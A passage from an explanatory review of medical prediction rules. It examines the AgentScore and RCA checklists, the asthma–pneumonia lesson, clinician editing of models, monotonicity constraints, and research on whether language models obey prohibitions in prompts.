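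Replacing the whole procedure with a single language model that wrote a checklist without tests or feedback lowered the mean AUROC from 0.71 to 0.59. Most of this drop seems to come from losing the tests, since a version that kept them but did not let the model improve its proposals over several rounds still scored 0.69. Dropping the overlap limit also gave 0.69. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 did nearly as well as GPT-5 in the full procedure, so the tests appear to matter more than the choice of model.

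The lung cancer result shows that passing the tests does not guarantee good performance on new patients. Every rule in those checklists had to reach 0.60 on the validation patients, but the checklists averaged 0.59 on the test patients. AgentScore tries many rules on the same validation patients, so some will pass by chance.

The kidney injury task raises the same question about labels as the diabetes data. Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. One of AgentScore's checklists for this task gives a point for creatinine in the top quarter of patients and another for a high ratio of urea to creatinine. The data can include measurements from up to 245 hours after admission, so some of these values may come from patients whose kidneys were already injured, in which case the checklist would detect the injury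 rather than predict it.

### A rule that passed the tests

A rule can also pass every test and still make little medical sense. One AgentScore checklist for predicting death in heart failure gives a point for creatinine from 1.5 to 5.0. A patient whose creatinine rises from 4 to 6 would lose the point, even though their kidneys appear to be getting worse.

The upper limit may reflect a real pattern. Patients on long-term dialysis often have a high creatinine even when they are stable, so those above 5.0 may have been less likely to die than would be expected from such a high value. The rule would be misleading for someone whose kidneys are failing for the first time. A pattern can persist in held-out data and still be dangerous to act on, as when asthma appeared to protect patients from dying of pneumonia.

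Defenders of performance testing can reply that if the upper limit harms predictions for patients with new kidney failure, a test on those patients would show it. This answer is only partial, because someone has to think of testing them separately, and that takes medical knowledge. An average over all patients with heart failure would not reveal the problem if the affected group was small.

### Comparison with established scores

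Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also compared AgentScore with existing scores on patients from places that had not supplied its training data. To predict death in intensive care, they built a checklist on one hospital's data and tested it on another's. Its AUROC was 0.74, higher than those of SOFA and SAPS-I, two older scores for severity of illness.

The established scores kept their original conditions, and only the number of points that counts as high risk was recalibrated. This is a fair way to compare finished scores, but SOFA was designed to describe organ failure, whereas AgentScore was trained on the outcome being tested. Optimal Checklists, an earlier method that builds checklists without a language model, reached 0.76 on the same task. The result therefore supports building checklists from data more than it supports using a language model to build them.

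The other comparison concerned death among people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. AgentScore learned from a British registry and was tested on a Canadian one. The comparators included a well-known one-variable rule (FEV₁ below 30%) and a set of criteria for referring patients for a lung transplant. FEV₁ is the volume of air a person can force out in one second, here as a percentage of the expected value.

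AgentScore did better than both, but its AUROC was only 0.60. Optimal Checklists had an AUROC of 0.45, worse than chance. The outcome affected 5% of the British patients and 32% of the Canadians. The two registries may therefore have defined it over different periods, which would make the test harder for any score.

The checklist that AgentScore produced for the British patients has four conditions, and two points count as high risk:

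- FEV₁ has fallen at least 15% from the patient's best in five years;
- FEV₁ is 50% or less;
- FEV₁ is 30% or less;
- the patient has had intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

Three of the four conditions use FEV₁. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less meets the second and third conditions and so scores two points. The checklist therefore contains almost exactly the one-variable rule that it outperformed, and adds other ways to qualify as high risk. The overlap limit did not prevent this because many patients who die have an FEV₁ between 30% and 50%, so the two conditions flag different enough groups.

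This comparison is also weak evidence of how well one variable can predict. A single cut-off divides patients into only two groups, while the checklist divides them into five, from 0 to 4 points, and a finer ranking usually has a higher AUROC. Ranking the Canadian patients by FEV₁ without a cut-off would have been more informative.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues do not recommend using any of their scores directly in patient care without further testing.

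### The case against cut-offs

Many statisticians would take the argument for performance further and object to the cut-offs themselves. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, argue that turning a measurement into a yes-or-no variable throws away information. Splitting patients at the median reduces statistical power about as much as discarding a third of them.

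If a variable is normally distributed, the correlation between its exact value and a yes-or-no split at the median is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The split keeps the square of this, 2/π or about 64%, of the information about a straight-line relationship and loses the other 36%.

The glucose rule separates patients with values of 123 and 125, which are nearly the same, and treats 125 and 190 alike. By interpolation from the RCA summary, about half of the patients with a glucose between 124 and 142 are in the diabetes group. Above 168, the share is at least 73%. A doctor would want to know which of these ranges a patient is in, but the rule makes the same prediction for both.

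Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) make a similar argument in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* and warn especially about choosing the cut-off that fits the data best. Such a cut-off partly reflects chance, so it makes the variable look more strongly associated with the outcome than it is. They conclude that dichotomising is unnecessary for analysis and recommend keeping explanatory variables continuous.

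Defending short rules purely on performance runs into a serious problem, because the model that does best on new patients will often use exact values and many variables, and nobody can write it as a short rule. The hospital results partly support this. Decision trees, which use cut-offs but can have many of them, had a higher AUROC than AgentScore on six of the eight tasks, and logistic regression was at least 0.04 better for lung cancer and chronic lung disease. But AgentScore did better than both on the two tasks on death in hospital, so using simple cut-offs does not always reduce performance by much.

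Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues reply that a score has to work at the bedside, where a doctor can add points but cannot multiply an exact glucose value by a coefficient. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that equal weights often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones. A slightly less accurate score that doctors use correctly could well help more patients than a more accurate model they do not use.

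However, missing test results can make AgentScore less accurate at the bedside. If it cannot estimate a missing result reliably, it treats the condition that depends on that result as not met, so a very ill patient who has had few tests may score low. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues removed a quarter of the measurements at random, the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care fell from 0.74 to 0.69.

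The reply also depends on who applies the rule. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept that more complicated weights are reasonable when software calculates the score in advance. In RCA a language model applies the rules, and in MHL a program does, so nobody has to remember cut-offs or do arithmetic. The remaining argument for cut-offs in those systems is that a doctor can read a short rule and object to it.

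## The view that clinicians should decide

A doctor who reads a rule may notice a fault that neither the prompt nor the test data would reveal. On this view, clinicians should read every rule before anyone uses it, and should be able to change or remove it. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, argued in lecture slides that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use on real patients until a human expert could understand and edit it. His reason goes back to a one-variable rule about asthma.

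### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that compared machine learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. One method learned explicit rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

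The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But the project was meant to predict who could safely stay at home, and a doctor who followed the rule would have denied asthma patients the treatment that was keeping them alive.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided against using them on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving out asthma patients and retraining. But they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive intensive treatment and so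 appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

### Why test data could not expose the rule

Suppose, using invented figures, that pneumonia patients with asthma have a 25% risk of dying if they stay at home and a 5% risk in intensive care, while other patients have an 11% risk. Hospitals send all 1,000 asthma patients to intensive care, and 50 die. If researchers put 700 of these patients in the training data and 300 in the test data, they will find a death rate of about 5% in both groups, and the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death will look correct. Testing on more patients would only make the 5% estimate more precise. If doctors then follow the rule and treat the next 1,000 asthma patients at home, about 250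 will die.

The test data show the risk of death under the care that patients received. To decide whether to admit someone, a doctor needs to know the risk without that care, and few of the hospitals' asthma patients went without it. Those few would also be misleading, because doctors would mostly have kept the mildest cases out of intensive care. A model could not have adjusted for treatment either, since the 46 variables in one of the datasets cover medical history, examination, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not what the hospital did next.

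Caruana and colleagues returned to this dataset of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died, and compared five methods on 4,352 test patients. Their method had the highest AUROC, 0.86, but its model still included the asthma effect. Removing the effect would be more likely to lower the test score than to raise it, because asthma patients in the test data died less often. A randomised trial that sent some asthma patients home would settle the question, but it would usually be unethical.

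A language model instructed to respect medical knowledge might also have deleted the asthma rule. But clinicians know how their own hospital treats patients, which is often missing from both textbooks and records, so they can explain the pattern as well as reject it.

### Which learned rules experts accept

Clinicians can only decide about rules they are willing to consider. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied this willingness using rules for detecting early dementia. Their data came from an Alzheimer's disease registry and included each person's age, sex, education and answers to two short tests of memory and orientation. Doctors normally add up the errors on such a test and apply a cut-off to the total. Pazzani and colleagues instead used FOCL, a program that learns an ordered list of rules and makes its prediction from the first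 rule that fits the patient.

Some of the rules were bizarre. One predicted that a patient was normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street. FOCL builds a rule one condition at a time, and each new condition has to separate only the patients who meet the earlier ones, so later conditions depend on few patients and can easily get the direction of an association wrong by chance. Several conditions may also fit the data equally well, and the program has no medical basis for choosing among them.

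Pazzani and colleagues then let the user specify in advance the direction in which each variable could change the prediction. More errors and greater age could count only towards impairment, and more education only against it. When FOCL searches for a rule that predicts "normal", it can test the condition "fewer than two mistakes in recalling the address" but not "more than two mistakes". This is a monotonicity constraint, which means that if one variable rises and the others stay the same, the prediction can change in only one direction.

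The constraint did not reduce accuracy, and accuracy was a poor guide to whether the directions made sense. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the lists were 90.7% accurate with the constraint and 90.6% without it, although an average list without it had 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed all the directions, so that, for example, greater age counted against dementia, accuracy fell only to 88.1%. With 105 test patients in each division, that is a loss of fewer than three correct predictions, which could easily go unnoticed in a single test.

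To find out whether the directions mattered to doctors, Pazzani and colleagues printed 16 lists learned with the constraint and 16 learned without it, each on its own sheet, in random order. Two neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list.

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 (worked with the project and knew its aim) | 3.25 | 5.56 |
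| Neurologist 2 (independent, did not know the aim) | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both preferred the constrained lists. Their ratings were also more closely related to the number of wrong-way conditions than to the length of the list. Length made almost no difference to the independent neurologist's ratings.

An average of 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal, and the last rule in one of the constrained lists may explain why. It predicts that anyone with more than 17 years of education is normal, but the rules before it limit it to people who made at least two mistakes recalling the address and at least two saying the months backwards. Someone with a doctorate who did badly on both tasks would pass the screening. The direction is acceptable, since dementia is less common among people with more education, but the rule has the same fault as the BMI rule, because education alone cannot outweigh those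 errors.

In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), Pazzani, Mani and Shankle repeated the comparison on two datasets, one on dementia and one on the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. *Monotonicity* (1997) reports that a constraint improved predictions by a statistically significant amount on a medical diagnosis problem. In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012), Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich argue that constraints of this kind, like other prior knowledge, help when the dataset is small.

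A direction constraint would have blocked the rejected CRT and heart disease rules, and the asthma rule too if a clinician had stated that asthma can only raise the risk. It would also have removed the upper limit from AgentScore's creatinine condition. In MHL, a language model states such directions, but the program does not have to follow them. The constraint needs more care for a variable such as body temperature, because both high and low values are dangerous and the correct direction therefore changes partway along the scale.

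### Editing what a model has learned

A constraint works only if someone thinks of it before training. Clinicians can also look at a finished model and correct it, provided that its parts are separate enough to change one at a time. The method of Caruana and colleagues belongs to a family of models with this property, called generalised additive models (GAMs):

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

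Here β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is a curve that converts one variable into risk points. The version Caruana and colleagues used also includes a few curves for pairs of variables. One extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a pneumonia patient's risk of death from the average of 11% to 25%. The asthma "curve" has two values, one for patients with asthma and one for the rest. Setting both to zero removes asthma's own effect without changing the other curves.

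*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that displays these curves and lets users redraw them. After each edit, it recalculates the model's performance for all patients or for a subgroup, and shows what the affected patients have in common. It also keeps a history of the edits, which lets users record their reasons and undo changes.

Two physicians on the team worked with the other researchers to correct two models. One model used the records of 26,564 patients to predict which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other used the pneumonia data from the 1990s.

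| Model | Variable | What the model had learned | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Temperature | A peak in risk near 35.6°C (96°F), and dips in high fever | Removed the peak and the dips |
| Sepsis | Breathing rate | Lower risk at extremely low rates, and an uneven rise at high ones | Stopped the fall at low rates and made the risk rise steadily or stay level at high ones |
| Sepsis | Systolic blood pressure | Lower risk when pressure was more than 15 mmHg below normal for the child's age | Kept the risk at its level for 15 mmHg below normal |
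| Pneumonia | Age | A sudden jump between 86 and 87, and a sharp fall after 100 | Made the rise gradual from 81 to 87, and gave the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones |
| Pneumonia | Asthma | Lower risk of death | Removed the effect |

Several of these edits rely on knowledge of how doctors work. The model gave children with a temperature of about 39.4 to 40°C a slightly lower risk than children just below that range. The team suspected that doctors gave these children medicine for the fever and waited to see whether it worked, so treatment for sepsis came too late to be counted. The physician flattened the dip because it could make such children look healthier than they were. The physician also smoothed the risk at high breathing rates, but kept a level stretch that a straight line would have removed, because asthma and bronchiolitis often cause moderately fast breathing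 in children who do not have sepsis.

The edit for patients over 100 affected only 28 people, disproportionately women, and lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. That change is too small to show whether the edit was right. People who live past 100 may really be hardier than people of 90, but the physicians changed the curve because they did not want to risk depriving old people of care on so little evidence.

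The asthma edit is also a compromise. It gives asthma patients an average risk, although their risk is probably higher without intensive treatment. That higher risk cannot be estimated from the data because the asthma patients in it were treated intensively, which is also why testing on the data could not show that the rule was unsound.

Clinicians can also judge which errors are worse. Very low blood pressure readings in the sepsis data were probably measurement errors, but the physician still wanted the model to treat them as high risk, because missing a child with sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Under RCA's instructions, by contrast, the model should give outliers little weight. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm there. The reported cases show what two physicians chose to change, but not whether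 patients did better as a result.

### Clinicians and rules from language models

Clinicians have recently begun to review rules that language models wrote. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate NICE recommendations on pancreatic and lung cancer into logical rules that a computer can run. Their simplest example is a rule that a patient with obstructive jaundice (jaundice from a blocked bile duct) should have a CT scan of the pancreas. Like the repaired BMI rule, this rule has one condition and recommends a test instead of predicting a disease.

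Three clinicians independently checked every rule against the NICE text, using a plain-English version shown beside the code. They marked each rule as correct, incorrect, missing key information or containing invented content, and noted recommendations that had produced no rule. The main method produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Most recommendations were converted into rules correctly, and agreement between the reviewers was moderate to high. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent", and invented content was rare.

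These reviewers had an easier task than someone checking a rule from RCA, because they could compare each rule with an official text. RCA's rules are learned from patient data, so there is no such text to compare them with.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked clinicians about rules selected on patient data. Eighteen clinicians from six countries compared four AgentScore checklists with matching scores from FasterRisk, assuming that both predicted equally well. They found the AgentScore checklist closer to the reasoning in guidelines in 85% of 72 comparisons, and would have preferred to deploy it in 81%. Overall, 12 clinicians preferred AgentScore, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference.

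The 72 comparisons came from only 18 people, so they are weaker evidence than 72 separate opinions would be. The questions were also about whole checklists, so a clinician could reasonably prefer a checklist that looks like a guideline and overlook one odd condition in it, such as an upper limit on creatinine.

### Slow reviews and disagreeing experts

One objection is that review takes too long. AgentScore can propose up to 300 rules for one dataset. At two minutes a rule, a clinician would need ten hours, and a second opinion would double that. Larger models would take even longer. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, and they accept that experts cannot examine so many carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, or showing a doctor the terms that matter most for one patient. Sorting by average importance could still rank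 a dangerous effect low if it concerns few patients, as a pregnancy effect might.

This objection is weaker for short rules. A finished AgentScore checklist has at most six conditions, so reviewing only the checklist would take a clinician at most 12 minutes at the same pace. Reviewing every revision of RCA's rule base would be impractical, but a hospital could have someone read the final version before using it.

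Disagreement is harder to deal with. The two neurologists in the dementia study gave the same constrained lists average ratings of 5.56 and 2.38, so whether a hospital adopted a list might depend on whom it asked. Wang and colleagues saw similar differences when seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. Five thought one unexpected pattern made sense. Two of the five removed it anyway, for different reasons, one kept it, and another wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that people could add whatever relationship they liked to a model. GAM Changer's history shows each edit but not whether it was justified. Even if clinicians agreed, that wouldn't show how reliably they recognise an unsound rule.

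### When a surprising rule is a discovery

Clinicians who remove every unfamiliar rule will sometimes remove a correct one. Shankle, Mani and colleagues (1997), in *Detecting very early stages of dementia from normal aging*, found that the simplest and most sensitive test for the earliest stages of dementia was a single question about forgetting. Adding some of the other questions from two standard tests made the classification worse. Neurologists know that forgetting is a sign of dementia, but many might have expected the longer tests to do better, and a reviewer who rejected one-variable rules on principle would have rejected this one.

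The asthma rule was a dangerous guide to who can stay at home, but it also showed that intensive treatment had worked very well for these patients.

A hospital can keep a surprising rule for study without using it for predictions. Caruana and colleagues took this approach when they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death in the pneumonia model. The original project had not recognised these two effects. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more intensive care, and proposed to remove or edit the effects if an investigation confirmed this. Pazzani and colleagues planned a softer version of their constraint, which would allow a wrong-way condition only if no acceptable condition was informative enough. They also thought explaining such conditions could lead to new insights.

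Holding a rule back requires a record of it. RCA's checking model would probably delete a surprising but correct rule, though MHL's history of earlier programs would preserve it. A useful record would include the number of patients the rule covered, their outcomes and their treatment, since a difference in treatment explained the asthma rule.

Delay in using a rule does harm if the rule turns out to be true. The harm is probably small for a rule that would reduce someone's care, because the patient continues to receive the usual treatment. It could be much larger for a rule that detects a serious disease doctors are missing, so such a rule should be investigated first.

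## Whether instructions keep unsound rules out

Few clinicians have time to read every rule a model produces, so it would help if the model did not write unsound ones. The easiest way to attempt this is to instruct the model to avoid them. RCA's prompts require medical support for every rule and quote the BMI rule as an example to avoid. If these instructions work, RCA should write sounder rules than it would without them, and it might also predict better. Shao and colleagues measured the predictions and the explanations, but not the rules.

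### RCA's scores beside the always-no baseline

Besides accuracy and MCC, Shao and colleagues report the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

F1 is closer to the lower of sensitivity and PPV. The rule that the imaginary hospital tried on 100 patients has a sensitivity of 70% and a PPV of 28%, so its F1 is 0.40. Always predicting "no disease" has an F1 of 0 because it finds none of the patients who have the disease.

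| Dataset | Always-no accuracy | Model in RCA | Accuracy | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | 90% | GPT-4.1 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| CRT | 90% | Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Diabetes | 63% | GPT-4.1 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Diabetes | 63% | Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Heart disease | 80% | GPT-4.1 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Heart disease | 80% | Qwen2.5-72B | 56% | 0.05 | 0.13 |

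On CRT and heart disease, RCA is less accurate than always predicting "no disease". The baselines in the table come from the full datasets, but the comparison also holds in the test sets. The published scores imply that 4 of the 63 CRT patients and 42 of the 193 heart disease patients in the test sets were ill, so always predicting "no disease" would have been right for 94% of the CRT patients and 78% of the heart disease patients.

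For GPT-4.1 on CRT, RCA's accuracy of 87.3% on 63 patients means 55 correct predictions and 8 errors. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), so an F1 of 0.20 with 8 errors means one true positive. RCA therefore found one of the four patients with a clot, missed three and raised five false alarms. Flagging six patients at random would find at least one of the four about a third of the time.

GPT-4.1 without a rule base found three of the four clots but raised 51 false alarms. RCA avoided 46 of these false alarms but missed two more clots. By net-benefit reasoning, RCA is the better choice if a missed clot is less than 23 times as bad as a false alarm (46 divided by 2). It also beats always predicting "no clot" if a missed clot is more than five times as bad. Many doctors would probably put the ratio between 5 and 23, so low accuracy does not make RCA useless here. However, these ratios depend on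 one or two patients.

Shao and colleagues also ran RCA on an expanded set of 1,891 CRT patients. RCA raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 28% to 83%, but its MCC only from 0.053 to 0.056. The model flagged far fewer patients but barely improved at choosing which ones to flag. Qwen2.5's MCC rose more, from 0.008 to 0.105, slightly above the 0.094 of CatBoost, a standard statistical learning method.

On diabetes, both versions of RCA clearly beat the baseline, but so did plain GPT-4.1, which was right for 62 of the 83 test patients, the same number as RCA with GPT-4.1. The published F1-scores are 0.60 with RCA and 0.33 without, but the 0.33 does not fit the model's accuracy, since with 21 errors it would require 5.25 true positives. The accuracy and MCC of plain GPT-4.1 together imply 15 true positives and an F1 of 0.59, while RCA had 16 true positives. (The F1 for Qwen2.5 on heart disease has the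 same problem and should be about 0.32.) A rule base written under a warning about the BMI rule therefore made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's predictions of diabetes.

### RCA without the checking step

Shao and colleagues removed the parts of RCA one at a time to see what each contributes. The version without the checking model comes closest to a test of the instructions. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and MCC, except for Qwen2.5 on heart disease, where the F1 is not used.

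| Dataset and model | Ill patients found, with the check | Ill patients found, without it | False alarms, with the check | False alarms, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT, GPT-4.1 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 5 | 10 |
| CRT, Qwen2.5-72B | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Heart disease, GPT-4.1 | 10 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 17 | 78 |
| Heart disease, Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 42 | 29 of 42 | 62 | 110 |

With GPT-4.1 on CRT, RCA made 13 errors without the check and 8 with it, and found one clot either way. In the other three rows, the check reduced both the false alarms and the number of ill patients found. It seems to have helped most with GPT-4.1 on heart disease, where RCA flagged a larger share of healthy patients (52%) than of ill ones (40%) without the check, but a smaller share (11% compared with 24%) with it.

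The check made less difference for diabetes, the disease for which the prompts quote the BMI rule. GPT-4.1 was right for 62 patients with the check and 61 without it, and Qwen2.5 was right for 65 with the check and 61 without it.

These comparisons cannot show whether the sentence about BMI works. Removing the checking model also removes its several other functions. The rule-writing prompt also contains the BMI sentence, so the version without the check still had it.

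Nobody counted the unsound rules with and without the instruction. Prediction scores are a poor substitute for that count, because some unsound rules improve them. The reversed CRT rule, which predicts "no CRT" after an earlier clot, would have prevented false alarms in a model that flagged 54 of 63 patients. So a checking model that kept this rule could score better in the table than one that deleted it.

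### Whether models obey a prohibition

RCA's results leave the question open, so the best evidence comes from simpler tasks in which a program can count violations. In most of these, a prohibition helps. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using five forbidden words. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt did not list them and in 91% when it did. For gpt-oss-20b, listing the words raised the figure from 25% to 72%, and to 97% if the model could reason before answering.

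The reasoning model's remaining violations were all words that shared a root with a forbidden word. Similarly, a model that avoids the rule "if BMI is above 25, predict diabetes" might use a cut-off of 30 instead, or replace BMI with waist circumference, and the new rule would have the same fault.

A prohibition works less well when the forbidden answer is the natural one. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small relative of one of RCA's models, 2,500 questions with one-word answers. Each question appeared once plainly and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana measured how likely the model was to give that word without the instruction (P₀), and fitted a curve to the violations:

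Probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

The formula gives 5% at P₀ = 0 and 45% at P₀ = 1. The BMI rule is probably nearer the upper end, because texts about diabetes often mention weight. A prohibition may therefore be least effective against the rules a model is most likely to write.

Naming a forbidden word in an instruction can make the model more likely to use it. In Rana's experiment, this happened on about 16% of the questions. The share was 27% among questions where the model's most likely answer broke the prohibition and 13% among the others. Most violations, however, happened because the instruction lowered the word's probability too little.

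Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that such a rebound occurs immediately after the instruction and grows when longer or more meaningful text follows. RCA's rule-writing prompt similarly puts its warning about BMI before the statistical summary, the old rules and up to 25 patient records, many of which mention BMI. But Mann and colleagues also found that repetition helps a model suppress the forbidden idea, and RCA repeats its warning in the checking prompt.

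Other experiments suggest that the rebound has limits. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept remains detectable in a model's internal activity after the model is told to suppress it, but usually less strongly than when the prompt simply mentions it. If this holds for rules, quoting the BMI rule as a bad example is riskier than leaving it out, but safer than mentioning it without comment.

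Models also have trouble with the word "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found that in 37% to 71% of cases they still gave the answer to the question without "not", in this example Madrid. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models react internally to a negation, but often too weakly to change the answer, which agrees with Rana's result. In an audit by Elkins and Chun, cited in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation.

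### Many instructions at once

RCA's rule-writing prompt contains eight or nine instructions, depending on how one counts them. If a model followed each of eight instructions 95% of the time, independently, it would follow all eight only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured this effect in 15 models, with 1 to 12 instructions per prompt. The instructions concerned features a program can check, such as forbidden letters, word counts and the number of paragraphs. With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Failures on different instructions were nearly independent, so no particular pair of instructions explained the failures.

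Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2 followed every instruction in 19% of prompts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 64%. The rate was 17% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 50% for Claude 4.7 Opus, though Opus is also a larger model than Sonnet. Even GPT-5.5 fell below 50% once a prompt had seven instructions. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is older than these GPT models.

Vasileva also let models correct their own answers, which is roughly what RCA's checking step does, but this delayed the collapse by only one or two instructions. The percentages may not apply to RCA, because writing exactly 50 words is harder than being brief, and one unsound rule among ten is a smaller failure than an unusable answer. But the results suggest that each warning added to a prompt makes the model somewhat less likely to follow the others.

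A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by enforcing a prohibition with a program. Candussio and colleagues blocked the forbidden words while Gemma was generating text, and compliance rose to 98.5%. Pazzani and colleagues enforced a prohibition on rules in this way when they gave FOCL a direction constraint. A script could also easily reject any rule that predicts diabetes from BMI alone if the rules have a fixed format, as they do in AgentScore. RCA's rules are free text, so a program would first have to work out which variables each rule uses.

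### What a bad example can teach

The BMI sentence is meant as an example, and the checking prompt tells the model to delete similar rules. The stated reason, that BMI alone cannot predict diabetes, does little to clarify what counts as similar. The model could delete every rule that uses BMI, only those with a cut-off of 25, or every rule that uses a single variable. The last option would also remove rules based on a single diagnostic test for diabetes.

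A model's ability to learn from bad examples in a prompt probably depends on how capable it is. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews work on such examples and concludes that they help less when a model is weaker at reasoning and following instructions. Using them to warn against unsound rules may therefore help least with the models that most need the warning.

Research on training gives stronger results, but they apply less directly to RCA, which does not change the model itself. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that warnings made almost no difference when models were trained on insecure computer code. Models trained with warnings not to use the code wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before training. In contrast, *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025)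 finds that in one phase of training, a bad example can improve accuracy ten times as much as a good one, and that near misses are especially useful.

These findings are compatible if the training method matters. A model trained to continue a text will learn the insecure code along with the warning around it. Training that makes the bad output less likely gives the model a clear signal that the output is bad. A prompt gives no such signal, so the model has to infer from the wording that the quoted rule is bad.

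Near misses could still be useful in prompts. The BMI rule is a near miss because it uses a real risk factor in the right direction. Showing it beside the repaired version, which recommends a blood test, would make it much clearer what is wrong. RCA's prompts for writing and checking rules contain no example of an acceptable rule. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) keeps bad examples out of the prompt. Its method takes questions that a model tends to get wrong, finds similar questions with correct answers, and shows the model only those.

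### Prompts that state what a rule should contain

A prompt can also describe a good rule without mentioning bad ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) provides some evidence for this approach. In that study, models wrote out reasoning for a question while already knowing the answer. Their reasoning depended more on the answer when they were told not to reveal it, and less when they were given a plan for the structure of the reasoning. Rana also suggests replacing "do not say X" with a description of what to say, but has not tested it.

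For medical rules, the closest comparison of prompts is *Large language models for generating rules, yay or nay?* by Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write triage rules that sort remotely monitored COVID-19 patients into green, amber and red, and compared these with the rules clinicians had written for a real system, PiMS. They tried four techniques: giving step-by-step instructions, asking the model to play an expert, asking it to reason first, and showing it an example. The prompt with an example produced the rules closest to the clinicians' rules, although its only example was about bank fraud.

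Even those rules were not very close to the clinicians' rules. PiMS has 41 rule sets, and the models usually wrote about three. In GPT-4's rules, Sivasothy and colleagues counted 7 matches with the clinicians' rules, 16 wrong cut-offs, 18 wrong operators (such as "at least" or "and") and 43 extra conditions. GPT-3.5 had only one match. Both models left out muscle pain, diarrhoea and a runny nose, and their rules varied over ten runs of the same prompt. Newer models would very likely do better.

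The 43 extra conditions are a warning about RCA's approach because they are the opposite of the BMI rule's fault. Suppose the clinicians' rule puts every patient with a temperature of 38°C or more in the red group, and the model adds "and is short of breath". The longer rule looks more careful but misses patients with a fever who breathe normally. The fraud example had two conditions in each branch, joined by "and", and the models may have copied its form. An example can evidently help, but it may also influence how many conditions a model writes. A prompt that warns only against short rules could make extra conditions more common.

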